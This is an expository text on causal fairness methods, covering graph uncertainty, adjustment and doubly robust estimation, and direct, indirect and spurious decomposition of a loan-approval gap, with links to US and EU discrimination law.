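Engineers face the same uncertainty when they choose a model's inputs. A model satisfies counterfactual fairness if it uses only variables that the sensitive attribute does not affect, but it can be unclear which variables those are when an arrow's direction is unknown. Zuo, Wei and colleagues (2022) showed in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* how to sort variables into those the attribute definitely affects, possibly affects, and definitely does not affect. Their strict method uses only the definitely unaffected variables, while a relaxed method also uses the possibly affected ones.

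They tested both on simulated data from 100 random graphs at each of four sizes. For graphs with 10 variables, the average results were:

| Model | Unfairness | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Uses everything | 0.288 | 0.621 |
| Leaves out only the sensitive attribute | 0.200 | 0.637 |
| Relaxed | 0.023 | 1.031 |
| Strict | 0.000 | 1.137 |

Unfairness here is the average change in a person's prediction when the attribute changes. Leaving out the attribute removed less than a third of this unfairness, because other variables still carried the attribute's effect.

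If no recorded variable affects the attribute, the "possibly" group is empty, even if other arrows remain undecided. Zuo and colleagues made this assumption for sex in a dataset of 395 students' mathematics grades. In the learned graph, sex affected study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. Without these variables, unfairness fell from 0.761 to zero, while prediction error rose only from 3.49 to 3.51. The zero is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems, because the researchers used the learned graph both to choose the inputs and to measure unfairness.

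In the loan example, the same assumption means the arrow must run from group to region. This is cautious for a lender deciding which inputs to drop, but it can lead an auditor to overstate the total effect.

Dropping every affected variable can make a model much less accurate. In *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024) instead keep all the variables and penalize unfairness during training. The penalty depends on how much the predictions would change if the attribute were set to a different value. An engineer can also name variables whose influence is acceptable, such as physical strength for a construction job. The method can calculate the penalty from a single partly directed graph only if no undecided line connects the attribute or an acceptable variable to any remaining variable. Otherwise, it considers each valid way of directing those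 lines and averages the unfairness across them.

Averaging an effect across graphs can hide a serious problem under one of them. Suppose the lender's model scores applicants only by region, as Ŷ = 0.2 + 0.2Z. If group affects region, the total effect of group on the score is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Otherwise, the effect is zero. The average is 0.04, which is wrong under both graphs.

In the researchers' simulations, a suitable penalty achieved low unfairness with only a modest loss of accuracy, including when GES had learned the graph. They also tested the method on loan defaults, comparing borrowers aged 23 and 30. The strict approach was impossible here because age affected every other variable in the learned graph. Unfairness again fell as the penalty rose, but the researchers measured it as the raw gap between predictions for the two age groups in the test records, which equals the effect of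 age only if nothing confounds age. The method also does not extend to effects along particular paths.

Chikahara learns a graph over clusters of variables, finds the possible sets of clusters to adjust for, and penalises the largest unfairness that any set gives, instead of the average. Using clusters reduces the number of independence tests, but the engineer must choose clusters that do not create a cycle. In the loan example, suppose region affects group and group affects job security. Putting region and job security in one cluster would then create arrows in both directions between that cluster and group.

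Chikahara compared the method with the 2024 one on three real datasets. Accuracy here is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Dataset | Unfairness, no penalty | Unfairness, averaging | Unfairness, clusters | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, averaging | Accuracy, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.874 | 0.812 | 0.829 |
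| German credit | 0.173 | 0.082 | 0.065 | 0.762 | 0.756 | 0.760 |
| OULAD (student records) | 0.061 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.697 | 0.641 | 0.660 |

The cluster method did better on every measure, although the difference in unfairness on Adult was far smaller than the variation between runs. The unfairness figures also depend on graphs from earlier papers, which Chikahara treated as correct. All three methods assume that no hidden variable affects two of the recorded ones.

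### Testing whether a remedy survives a change of graph

The effect of a fairness remedy can depend on the causal graph behind the data, even if the remedy doesn't use a graph. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* describes a tool that tests this. The tool learns an equivalence class of causal graphs from a dataset, fits a model to each graph, and uses the models to generate similar datasets. It discards simulated records that are too far from the real ones. Then it searches for two datasets on which the same remedy has opposite effects.

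The tool found such a pair for one of the simplest remedies, dropping the sensitive attribute. On data simulated from one graph for Adult, removing sex reduced the difference in true positive rates between men and women by 0.13. On data from another graph, it increased the difference by 0.09. The researchers also tested two methods that adjust a finished model's decisions to make its errors more equal. Threshold Optimizer passed in 5 of 15 combinations of dataset and model, and Calibrated Equalized Odds in 2 of 15.

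These counts probably overstate how much the verdict depends on the arrows. Some failures involved two copies of the same graph that differed only in the strength of the effects. The researchers also accept graphs in which occupation affects gender, because they reason that occupations shape how society sees gender. An analyst who uses "gender" to mean the sex on a person's record would rule out that arrow, and some of the failures might disappear.

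## Estimating the total effect of a sensitive attribute

Once an analyst has one or more defensible graphs, they can estimate the total effect under each:

P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0)).

Nobody can set an applicant's ethnic group, but under the right assumptions the lender's records are enough to calculate this difference.

### The adjustment formula

The raw approval rates are misleading when a back-door path connects A to Y. A back-door path is a chain of arrows that begins with an arrow into A. The loan example has one, A ← settlement history → Z → Y, and holding region fixed blocks it. More generally, holding any variable in the middle of a path fixed blocks the path, unless the variable is a collider. A collider already blocks the path, and holding it fixed opens the path.

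The back-door criterion requires the analyst to adjust for a set of variables that A does not affect and that together block every back-door path. *Good Controls*, a chapter of an online textbook, treats blocking these paths as the basic test of whether a variable is worth controlling for.

The formula for the adjustment follows from the two conditions. Splitting the applicants by region gives

P(Y = 1 | do(A = a)) = Σ_z P(Y = 1 | do(A = a), Z = z) × P(Z = z | do(A = a)).

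Because group does not affect region, changing everyone's group would leave them where they live, so the last term is just P(Z = z). Because no back-door path remains open within a region, setting the group to a gives the same approval rate there as observing it, so A = a can replace do(A = a) in the other term. The result is the adjustment formula:

P(Y = 1 | do(A = a)) = Σ_z P(Y = 1 | A = a, Z = z) × P(Z = z).

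A group's raw approval rate and the adjustment formula both average the group's approval rates across regions. The raw rate weights each region by the share of the group's applicants who live there, while the formula uses the share of all applicants who live there.

In the loan example, 60% of all applicants live in a prosperous region. The lender approves 73% of group 1 and 60% of group 0 in prosperous regions, and 53% and 40% in poorer ones. The formula gives

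A = 1: 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.53 = 0.65

A = 0: 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.52

The total effect is therefore 0.13 of the 0.21 gap, and the other 0.08 is spurious. Plečko and Bareinboim show that the spurious part can always be calculated by comparing each group's observed rate with its rate under the do-operator. Group 1's observed rate of 0.69 is 0.04 higher than its rate of 0.65 under the do-operator because its members live in better regions than the average applicant. Group 0's observed rate of 0.48 is 0.04 lower than the 0.52 under the do-operator because its members live in worse regions.

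If the arrow runs from A to Z instead, there is no back-door path to block, so the analyst should adjust for nothing. The total effect is then the raw gap of 0.21.

### Adjusting for too much

Suppose the analyst adjusts for job security as well as region. Among applicants with the same region and job status, the groups' approval rates differ by only 0.05. This correctly estimates the lender's bonus for group 1, but it underestimates the total effect by 0.08 because it leaves out the effect of group on jobs. *Bad Controls*, from an online guide to data analysis, calls this overcontrol bias. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) notes that analysts have long known that adding some variables to a regression moves its result away from the effect they want.

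Some analysts adjust for mediators on purpose. *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data* (Strittmatter and Wunsch, 2021) compares Swiss women with men who had the same occupation, education, management position and other characteristics. In the private sector, 7.3% of the men but only 3.1% of the women were in top management. If employers promote women less readily, comparing people at the same level removes that effect from the estimate. Strittmatter and Wunsch accept this because they are studying equal pay for equal work, taking people's careers as given.

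Adjusting for a variable that affects the attribute, but has no other connection to the outcome, can also make the estimate worse. *Bad Controls* simulates a case in which a treatment's true effect is 1 and a hidden confounder raises the estimate to 1.32. Adjusting for such a variable raises it further, to 1.99. The adjustment removes variation in the treatment that is unrelated to the confounder, so the confounder accounts for a larger share of what remains. In a fairness dataset, a grandparent's birthplace could cause this problem if it helps determine a person's ethnic group but affects the outcome in no other way.

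### Stratification, regression and weighting

Stratification applies the adjustment formula directly. The analyst calculates the difference between the groups' approval rates in each region, then averages the differences, weighting each by its region's share of all applicants. In the loan example, the difference is 0.13 in both regions, so the average is also 0.13.

The separate differences are worth examining because they can cancel out in the total effect. Plečko and Bareinboim describe an invented company that hires younger men 20 percentage points more often than younger women, and does the reverse with older applicants. If half the applicants are in each age group, the total effect of sex is zero even though sex affects every applicant's chances.

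Stratification stops working when there are many background variables, because too few people share each combination of values. Strittmatter and Wunsch had records for 1.13 million private-sector employees, but under their strictest definition of comparable workers, those employees fell into 844,100 strata.

Outcome regression avoids this by fitting a model that predicts approval from group and background. The analyst uses the model to predict each applicant's approval twice, once with A set to 1 and once with A set to 0, and averages the differences. The model can make predictions for rare combinations based on similar ones, but the estimate will be wrong if the model assumes the wrong relationship between background and approval, such as approval rising steadily with age when the lender prefers middle-aged borrowers. Strittmatter and Wunsch's regression-based estimates of the unexplained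 pay gap fell by about 5% to 19% when they used a more flexible model.

Inverse propensity weighting models group membership instead of approval. The propensity score, e(Z), is the probability that a person with background Z belongs to group 1. It is 2/3 in the prosperous regions and 1/4 in the poorer ones. Each member of group 1 gets a weight of 1/e(Z), and each member of group 0 gets 1/(1 − e(Z)), so people count more in regions where their group is less common. The calculation for 1,000 applicants is as follows.

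| Group and region | Applicants | Weight | Weighted applicants | Approval rate | Weighted approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, prosperous | 400 | 1.5 | 600 | 73% | 438 |
| Group 1, poorer | 100 | 4 | 400 | 53% | 212 |
| Group 0, prosperous | 200 | 3 | 600 | 60% | 360 |
| Group 0, poorer | 300 | 1.33 | 400 | 40% | 160 |

After weighting, both groups have 600 people in prosperous regions and 400 in poorer ones. Their approval rates are 65% and 52%, so the effect is again 0.13. Weighting does not require a model of how the lender makes decisions, but it fails if the propensity scores are wrong and becomes unstable if some are close to 0 or 1.

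### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation combines regression with weighting. Let μ₁(Z) and μ₀(Z) be the approval rates that a regression predicts for the two groups. The analyst calculates the following for each applicant and takes the average:

μ₁(Z) − μ₀(Z) + A(Y − μ₁(Z)) / e(Z) − (1 − A)(Y − μ₀(Z)) / (1 − e(Z)).

The first two terms are the regression estimate. The other two use the propensity weights to correct the regression's errors.

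Suppose the regression ignores region and predicts 0.69 for everyone in group 1 and 0.48 for everyone in group 0, which alone would give an effect of 0.69 − 0.48 = 0.21. In group 1, the predictions are 0.04 too low in prosperous regions and 0.16 too high in poorer ones, so the weighted correction is 0.6 × 0.04 − 0.4 × 0.16 = −0.04. In group 0, they are 0.12 too low in prosperous regions and 0.08 too high in poorer ones, so the correction is 0.6 × 0.12 − 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.04. Subtracting group 0's correction from group 1's gives −0.08, and the estimate becomes 0.21 − 0.08 = 0.13.

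The method also works if the regression is right but the analyst wrongly sets every propensity score to 0.5. The regression's errors average zero in every region, so weighting them incorrectly doesn't bias the estimate. If both models are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 0.21. Double robustness therefore requires only one of the two models to be right, but it doesn't help if region is missing from the data.

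### Double machine learning

An analyst with dozens of background variables may want to use machine learning to make the predictions. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems this causes. The first, regularization bias, occurs because machine-learning methods are designed to simplify the patterns they find, which biases their predictions. The second, overfitting bias, occurs because the methods also partly fit chance features of their training records, so their errors are related to those records.

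Double machine learning deals with the first problem by using a formula in which small prediction errors have almost no effect on the estimate, a property called Neyman orthogonality. It deals with the second by cross-fitting, which means making each prediction with a model that was not trained on that person's record. The simplest version works with residuals, the differences between actual and predicted values:

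1. Split the records at random into, say, five parts.
2. Set one part aside. On the other four, train one model to predict approval from the background variables and another to predict group from the same variables.
3. Apply both models to the part set aside, and subtract the predictions from the actual values.
4. Repeat until every part has had its turn.
5. Regress the approval residuals on the group residuals. The slope is the estimated effect.

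In the prosperous regions of the loan example, the overall approval rate is 0.687 and group 1 makes up 0.667 of the applicants. Group 1's approval rate there is 0.73, so its average residuals are 0.043 for approval and 0.333 for group membership, a ratio of 0.13. In the poorer regions, the residuals are 0.0975 and 0.75, which give the same ratio.

If the effect differed between regions, this version would give more weight to regions where the groups are more evenly mixed. The prosperous regions would get a weight of 64%, although only 60% of applicants live there. The analyst can instead estimate the average effect over all applicants by applying cross-fitting to the doubly robust formula.

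Ahrens and colleagues compared the methods in a simulation based on 9,915 records from a study of US workplace pensions. The true effect of being eligible for a pension plan on a household's financial assets was about $6,889. They used random forests throughout.

| Method | Average error | 95% intervals that contained the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust, with cross-fitting (double machine learning) | $47 | 94.5% |
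| Doubly robust, without cross-fitting | $142 | 91.1% |
| Outcome regression, with cross-fitting | $595 | 83.4% |
| Propensity weighting, with cross-fitting | $756 | 85.1% |

The comparison gives regression and weighting an advantage because their intervals used the true spread of the estimates across simulations, which an analyst with a single dataset would not know.

Double machine learning still requires reasonably accurate predictions, and Ahrens and colleagues warn that different but sensible choices of machine-learning method can lead to different conclusions. The estimate also depends on how the data are randomly split. In their study of hospital admissions and medical spending, an estimate based on 404 households ranged from $3,204 to $3,486 across five splits. They recommend repeating the analysis with several splits and reporting the median.

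*Disentangled Double Machine Learning for Accurate Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) attributes some inaccurate estimates to giving the models every background variable without separating confounders from variables that affect only the treatment or only the outcome. Including mediators is a more basic error. If the analyst adds job security to the background variables in the loan example, double machine learning will give 0.05, just as stratification does.

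### Profiles that occur in only one group

All of these methods need overlap, meaning that every background profile must occur in both groups, or 0 < P(A = 1 | Z = z) < 1 for every z. If a profile occurs in only one group, the other group has no one to compare those people with.

Near-failures produce extreme weights. Suppose 100 of a lender's 1,000 applicants come from a remote district, and only one of those 100 belongs to group 1. The propensity score in the district is 0.01, so this one applicant has a weight of 100 and represents a tenth of the pool. If the lender approves the application, the estimated effect will be about 10 percentage points higher than if it refuses.

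If nobody in the district belongs to group 1, stratification cannot compare the groups there. A regression will still produce an estimate by assuming that the pattern elsewhere also holds in the district, but there are no group 1 records from the district to test that assumption.

Lack of overlap is common even in very large datasets. Strittmatter and Wunsch found that 89% of women in the Swiss private sector and 70% in the public sector had no comparable men on at least one characteristic that determines wages. An analysis of the total effect would have better overlap because it would not match people on mediators such as occupation, and because men and women tend to have similar backgrounds, such as age and region of birth. Lack of overlap is likely to be a bigger problem for race or ethnicity where people live in segregated areas.

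A common remedy is trimming, which drops people whose propensity scores are too close to 0 or 1. Typical cut-offs are 0.01 and 0.05, but *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (Flachaire and Picard, 2025) points out that there is no agreed way to choose a cut-off. Strittmatter and Wunsch instead dropped men whose weights were in the top 0.5%.

Trimming makes estimates more stable but changes which people they describe. With a cut-off of 0.05, the analyst would drop all 100 applicants from the remote district, and the estimate would describe only the other 900. Flachaire and Picard add that applying such an estimate to the whole population amounts to assuming there is no discrimination among the people left out. This is a particular concern in studies of segregation, because trimming first removes people from the places where the groups are most separate.

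Another remedy is to merge rare categories, as in *PopResume* (2026), a test of AI résumé screeners. This puts more people from both groups in each category but leaves some confounding if the merged categories differ in ways that matter.

Flachaire and Picard also examine a benchmark from the economist David Neumark that avoids dividing by small propensity scores. In the loan example, the lender would approve everyone in a region at that region's current overall rate, 68.7% in the prosperous regions and 43.3% in the poorer ones. The groups' approval rates would still differ by 0.102 because of where their members live. The remaining 0.108 of the raw gap, which region does not explain, is smaller than the total effect of 0.13. Flachaire and Picard prove that when the effect is the same for everyone, this benchmark always gives a smaller unexplained part than the other standard ones. An analyst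 who uses it for stability should therefore not present the result as the total effect.

### Estimates from real datasets

*Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* (Kohankhaki, Raza and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effect of race on income in the Adult data and on mortgage approval in 466,566 loan records from Washington State. *CausalFairnessInAction* (Mahajan) presents an Amazon software package of the same name and applies it to Adult, COMPAS and a dataset of law students. Both studies report the parts of the total effect separately, and the table shows their sums. Small discrepancies are due to rounding or estimation.

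| Study | Outcome | Comparison | Raw gap | Total effect | Spurious part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohankhaki and colleagues | Income above $50,000 | White minus non-white | 0.104 | 0.047 | 0.057 |
| Kohankhaki and colleagues | Mortgage approval | White minus non-white | 0.041 | 0.050 | −0.009 |
| Kohankhaki and colleagues | Mortgage approval | Non-Asian minus Asian | 0.005 | 0.021 | −0.017 |
| Mahajan | Predicted income above $50,000 | Men minus women | 0.203 | 0.204 | 0.000 |
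| Mahajan | Predicted reoffending | Black minus white | 0.326 | 0.225 | 0.101 |
| Mahajan | Predicted law school grade | White minus Black | 0.978 | 0.983 | 0.000 |

For Asian mortgage applicants, the estimated effect is a disadvantage of about two percentage points, but the raw gap is only half a point because differences in background almost hide the effect.

That estimate depends on treating loan type and property type as background. If race affects family wealth, and wealth affects what people buy and how they finance it, both variables are mediators and some of the "spurious" part is an effect of race. The analysis also leaves out credit history, which may affect approval and differ between the groups. The Adult estimate likewise treats marital status as background.

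In two of Mahajan's three examples, the total effect is nearly the whole raw gap because the graphs have few or no background variables. The law school graph has none, and the Adult graph has only country of residence. When Binkytė and colleagues also treated age as a confounder in their analysis of Adult, the effect of sex fell. Mahajan's COMPAS graph includes age and sex as background variables, and they account for about a third of the gap.

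The outcomes in Mahajan's examples are predictions from models trained for the study, so the COMPAS figures do not describe the risk tool itself. Mahajan gives no margins of error. The package multiplies and adds estimated probabilities without a doubly robust correction, so errors in those probabilities directly affect the results. Processing 50,000 records takes from less than half a second to a second or two.

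Kohankhaki and colleagues also looked for groups in which race had a larger direct effect, and then trained a model to predict the outcomes. In the Adult data, the model's accuracy was 74% in the group with the largest estimated effects, compared with 87% overall. In the two mortgage analyses, it was 68% compared with 76%, and 67% compared with 77%. They see this as a sign of possible bias in the model. A simpler explanation is that race can have the largest effect on a yes-or-no outcome when the outcome is uncertain, and uncertain outcomes are also the hardest to predict.

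### What the software does

Several free packages carry out these calculations. DoWhy, a Python library, uses a causal graph to work out which variables to adjust for, then estimates the effect. It also runs checks, such as replacing the attribute with random values to see whether the effect disappears. EconML, another Python library, provides double machine learning and doubly robust methods, and can estimate how an effect varies between people. In Plečko and Bareinboim's R package, faircause, the user sorts the variables according to the Standard Fairness Model, and the package then estimates the total effect and its parts. Kohankhaki and colleagues used faircause for their study.

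The analyst still has to decide what the attribute means, supply or approve the graph, and judge whether the groups overlap enough to compare. For the lender's records, any of these packages could return 0.05, 0.13 or 0.21, depending on where the analyst puts region and job security in the graph. With enough records, the confidence interval around each figure would be narrow, because it reflects only sampling uncertainty. The analyst needs a separate sensitivity analysis to check whether an unrecorded cause could change the result.

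## Splitting the gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts

In the loan example, ethnic group has a total effect of 0.13 on approval. Part of this effect comes from the lender, which gives members of group 1 a bonus, and part comes from employers, who give them secure jobs more often. The lender can withdraw its bonus but can't change how employers hire, so an auditor needs to separate the two. The direct effect is the part of the total effect that passes through no measured mediator, and the indirect effect is the part that passes through mediators, here job security.

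### Controlled and natural effects

A controlled direct effect is the effect of the attribute when the mediator has the same fixed value for everyone:

P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1, M = m)) − P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0, M = m)).

In the loan example, the controlled direct effect is 0.05, whether everyone has a secure job (m = 1) or nobody does (m = 0). To calculate it, the analyst must adjust for every common cause of group and approval, and for every common cause of job security and approval. Under the assumptions of the Standard Fairness Model, adjusting for Z is enough. Plečko and Bareinboim show that the controlled direct effect is then the difference in approval rates between applicants from the two groups who share a region and job status.

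This measure has no indirect counterpart. Fixing everyone's job status shuts off the path through jobs, but no value of m shuts off the direct path instead. Natural effects, which Judea Pearl introduced in 2001, get around the problem by letting the mediator vary as it would have done anyway. Write Y(1, M(0)) for the outcome an applicant would have if the lender treated them as a member of group 1, but they had the job status they would have had as a member of group 0. With E for the average over all applicants,

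natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))].

The first line changes only the lender's treatment, which contributes 0.05. The second changes only the share of applicants with secure jobs, from 50% to 70%, which contributes 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The two add up to the total effect of 0.13.

Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, interpret the direct effect as the expected change in approvals if someone told the bank that its applicants from the disadvantaged group belonged to the other group, and nothing else about them changed. An experimenter could do this, but the indirect effect is harder to test by experiment because nobody can observe which job a particular member of group 0 would have had as a member of group 1.

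Natural effects therefore need stronger assumptions. Besides the common causes already mentioned, the analyst must adjust for any common cause of group and job security. There must also be no variable outside M, such as schooling, that is affected by group and affects both job security and approvals. The analyst can't treat schooling as background if group affects it, and leaving it out distorts both natural effects. If the records include schooling, the analyst can add it to M and measure the effect through schooling and job security together. The controlled direct effect is less sensitive to this problem, because some methods can adjust for recorded schooling even though group affects it.

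### Adding the parts up to the raw gap

The simplest split of the raw gap combines the natural effects with the spurious part from the previous section:

0.21 = 0.05 (direct) + 0.08 (indirect) + 0.08 (spurious).

These effects are averages over all applicants. Plečko and Bareinboim credit Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim (2018) with a refinement that calculates the direct and indirect effects for members of one group only. It starts from the approval rate of group 0 and changes one thing at a time until it reaches the rate of group 1.

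| Lender treats applicants as | Jobs are those of | Regions are those of | Approval rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | Group 0 | Group 0 | 0.48 | |
| Group 1 | Group 0 | Group 0 | 0.53 | 0.05 (direct) |
| Group 1 | Group 1 | Group 0 | 0.61 | 0.08 (indirect) |
| Group 1 | Group 1 | Group 1 | 0.69 | 0.08 (spurious) |

One formula, which Plečko (2026), in *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, states in a general form, produces every row:

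R(i, j, k) = Σ P(Y = 1 | A = i, Z = z, M = m) × P(M = m | A = j, Z = z) × P(Z = z | A = k),

where the sum runs over all values of z and m. The index i sets the group that the lender responds to, j the group whose jobs the applicants have, and k the group whose regions they live in. When all three are the same, the formula returns that group's observed approval rate, so the steps must add up to the raw gap:

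raw gap = [R(1,0,0) − R(0,0,0)] + [R(1,1,0) − R(1,0,0)] + [R(1,1,1) − R(1,1,0)].

Plečko and Bareinboim subtract the last two terms because they measure both in the opposite direction, from group 1 to group 0.

In the loan example the two versions give the same numbers. They differ when the size of the effect depends on background. Plečko and Bareinboim's invented company favours men among younger applicants and women among older ones. These biases cancel out over all applicants, so the natural direct effect is zero. But only about 41% of the female applicants are older, so women as a group are 3.6 percentage points less likely to get a job than they would be if the company treated them as men.

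Narrowing the group can also remove an effect. In another of their examples, an employer's direct discrimination against women averages 9.2 points but disappears among applicants with more than 20 years of education. If the employer hires only people with that much education, the smaller group is the relevant one.

### When the effect of a job depends on the group

Suppose the lender also gives members of group 1 an extra 10 points if they have a secure job:

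P(Y = 1 | A, Z, M) = 0.2 + 0.05A + 0.2Z + 0.4M + 0.1AM.

The approval rate for group 1 rises by 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 to 0.76, while the rate for group 0 stays at 0.48. The raw gap is now 0.28. The spurious part is still 0.08, so the total effect is 0.20.

The controlled direct effect is now 0.05 for people without a secure job and 0.15 for people with one. The natural direct effect weights these values by the job rates of group 0, which gives 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.10. The natural indirect effect is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, as before. The two natural effects add up to 0.18, not 0.20.

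The missing 0.02 is 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.5). If employers treated group 0 like group 1, another 20 in every 100 of its members would have secure jobs. Those people would get the lender's extra 10 points only if the lender changed its behaviour too. Neither natural effect includes this 0.02, because each is calculated by changing the behaviour of only the employers or only the lender.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total if the indirect effect is measured with the lender already treating everyone as a member of group 1. A secure job is then worth 50 points instead of 40, so the indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and adding the direct effect of 0.10 gives 0.20. The step-by-step decomposition does this automatically, since it changes the lender's treatment before the jobs. Changing the jobs first would work equally well, but would give an indirect effect of 0.08 and a direct effect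 of 0.12. To avoid choosing an order, Plečko and Bareinboim average the results of both orders, which here gives a direct effect of 0.11 and an indirect effect of 0.09.

The average is simpler to report, but the original figures are more useful to someone choosing a remedy. The approval rate for group 0 rises by 0.10 if only the lender changes, by 0.08 if only the employers change, and by 0.20 if both change.

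### Effects along chosen paths

An indirect effect can combine fair and unfair paths. A path-specific effect is the change in the outcome when the attribute changes along some paths and keeps its old value along all the others. Zhang and colleagues calculate it by dividing the variables that the attribute A directly affects into two groups. Those at the start of a chosen path respond as if A were 1, and the rest as if A were 0.

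In the version of the loan example where landlords kept group 0 out of the prosperous regions, region and job security are both mediators. The effect through region is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, the effect through job security is also 0.08, and the direct effect is 0.05. None of the gap is spurious in this graph, so the three effects add up to the raw gap of 0.21.

Some path-specific effects cannot be calculated from any number of records. Suppose that group affects schooling, and that schooling affects both job security and the lender's decision. Isolating the effect along the path from group to schooling to job security to approval would require schooling to take its group 1 value for employers and its group 0 value for the lender. A variable in this position is called a "recanting witness". Zhang and colleagues, who assume that the graph has no hidden common causes, cite a proof that a path-specific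 effect can be calculated from observational data exactly when there is no recanting witness. In the example, an analyst can still calculate the combined effect of all the paths through schooling.

### Deciding which paths are unfair

Dividing mediators into redlining and explaining variables, as Binkytė and colleagues did, requires a judgement about each one. Zhang and colleagues judge a variable by whether a decision-maker has an objective justification for using it. They argue that a lender has one for income but may have none for postcode.

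A path can also run through both redlining and admissible attributes, and definitions in the literature conflict on how to treat it. Zhang and colleagues count a path as discriminatory if it contains at least one redlining attribute. *CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025) uses a standard called justifiable fairness, which a model meets if every path from the sensitive attribute to the outcome contains at least one admissible attribute. Suppose landlords keep group 0 out of the prosperous regions, and living in one raises the chance of a secure job by 20 points. The path from group to region to job to approval then contributes 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.032, or 3.2 points, to the gap. If region is a redlining attribute and job security is admissible, these 3.2 points are discrimination under Zhang and colleagues' definition but acceptable under justifiable fairness.

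If the records show that people in prosperous regions repay no more reliably than others, the lender has little reason to use region. But if they repay somewhat more reliably, no statistic determines how much extra accuracy would justify the harm to group 0. A mediator can also carry both fair and unfair influences. *COMPAS Analysis*, an online worked example, points out that prior offences reflect policing, and possibly bias in the courts, as well as conduct.

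Spurious parts need the same kind of judgement. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a firm that hires accountants by a test on which women do better than men of the same age and older candidates do better than younger ones. Women tend to leave the profession earlier, so the female applicants are younger. They gain 14 percentage points from their advantage on the test and lose 14 from being younger, so there is no raw gap. Plečko and Bareinboim suggest that this might be acceptable if the women left willingly for other careers but not if bad conditions drove them out, although the firm's records would look the same in both cases.

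### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and indirect discrimination

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which is harm to a protected group from a practice that appears neutral. A defendant can answer a disparate impact claim by showing business necessity, meaning that the practice serves a real business need.

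Plečko and Bareinboim translate these doctrines into a procedure:

1. The analyst states which of Z and M count as business necessities.
2. If the confidence interval for the direct effect excludes zero, there is evidence of disparate treatment.
3. If M is not a business necessity and the interval for the indirect effect excludes zero, there is evidence of disparate impact.
4. If Z is not a business necessity and the interval for the spurious part excludes zero, that is also evidence of disparate impact.

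The first step largely determines the result. In the original loan example, 0.05 of the gap counts against the lender if region and job security are both business necessities, 0.13 if only one of them is, and the whole 0.21 if neither is. The procedure also accepts or rejects all the mediators together. A court might allow a risk tool to use adult convictions but not juvenile ones, and *COMPAS*, another worked example, explains that a three-way split is too coarse for some such requirements. Those require path-specific effects.

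The translation is only approximate. Claims of disparate treatment generally depend on intent, but an estimated direct effect includes the influence of every mediator missing from the records. Conversely, a lender that adopts region as a criterion to exclude group 0 discriminates deliberately, but its decisions may show no direct effect of group.

Courts and regulators also use simpler measures, such as the four-fifths rule, which Carey and Wu link to disparate impact law. Under this rule, it is a warning sign if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. The lender's ratio is 0.48 / 0.69 = 0.70. Dropping the 5-point bonus would end the direct discrimination but raise the ratio only to 0.48 / 0.64 = 0.75. If the lender also gave every applicant the average of 12 points for region, the approval rates would be 60% and 52%, and the ratio would be 0.87. The rule can be applied without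 a causal graph, but it doesn't show which change to make.

Disparate impact is better established in some areas of US law than in others. Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main statute on employment discrimination, in 1991. An employer whose practice causes a disparity must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims about housing, but required plaintiffs to show that the defendant's policy caused the disparity. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order did not take away employees' right to sue under Title VII, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. In lending, the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 does not mention disparate impact, and lawyers dispute whether the act covers it.

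A similar idea in European Union law is indirect discrimination. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000, which covers employment and services available to the public, applies when an apparently neutral criterion puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The criterion is lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The definition does not require that ethnicity caused people to fail the criterion. A bank's preference for prosperous regions could therefore be indirect discrimination even if the link between ethnicity and region is entirely spurious in the causal sense.

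### Sex, income and occupation

Zhang and colleagues measured path-specific effects in the Adult data and the 2001 Dutch census, with sex as the sensitive attribute and marital status as the only redlining attribute. They learned both graphs with the PC algorithm after sorting the variables into three tiers. They counted an effect as discrimination if it exceeded 0.05, a threshold they say comes from British legislation of 1975.

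| Data | Records | Outcome | Direct effect | Effect through marital status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 65,123 | Income | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| Dutch census | 60,421 | Occupation | 0.220 | 0.001 |

By their criterion, the Adult data contain indirect but not direct discrimination against women, and the Dutch data contain direct but not indirect discrimination.

The finding of discrimination in the Adult dataset depends on the choice of redlining attribute. Accepting marital status as an explanation would have left no discrimination above the threshold. The size of the effect through marital status is also suspicious. Marital status was reduced to two categories, so an effect of 0.175 requires the share of men in each category to differ from the share of women by at least 17.5 percentage points. Most marriages join a man and a woman, so a difference that large would be surprising in the general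 population. It may reflect which men and women the dataset includes, rather than an effect of sex on marriage.

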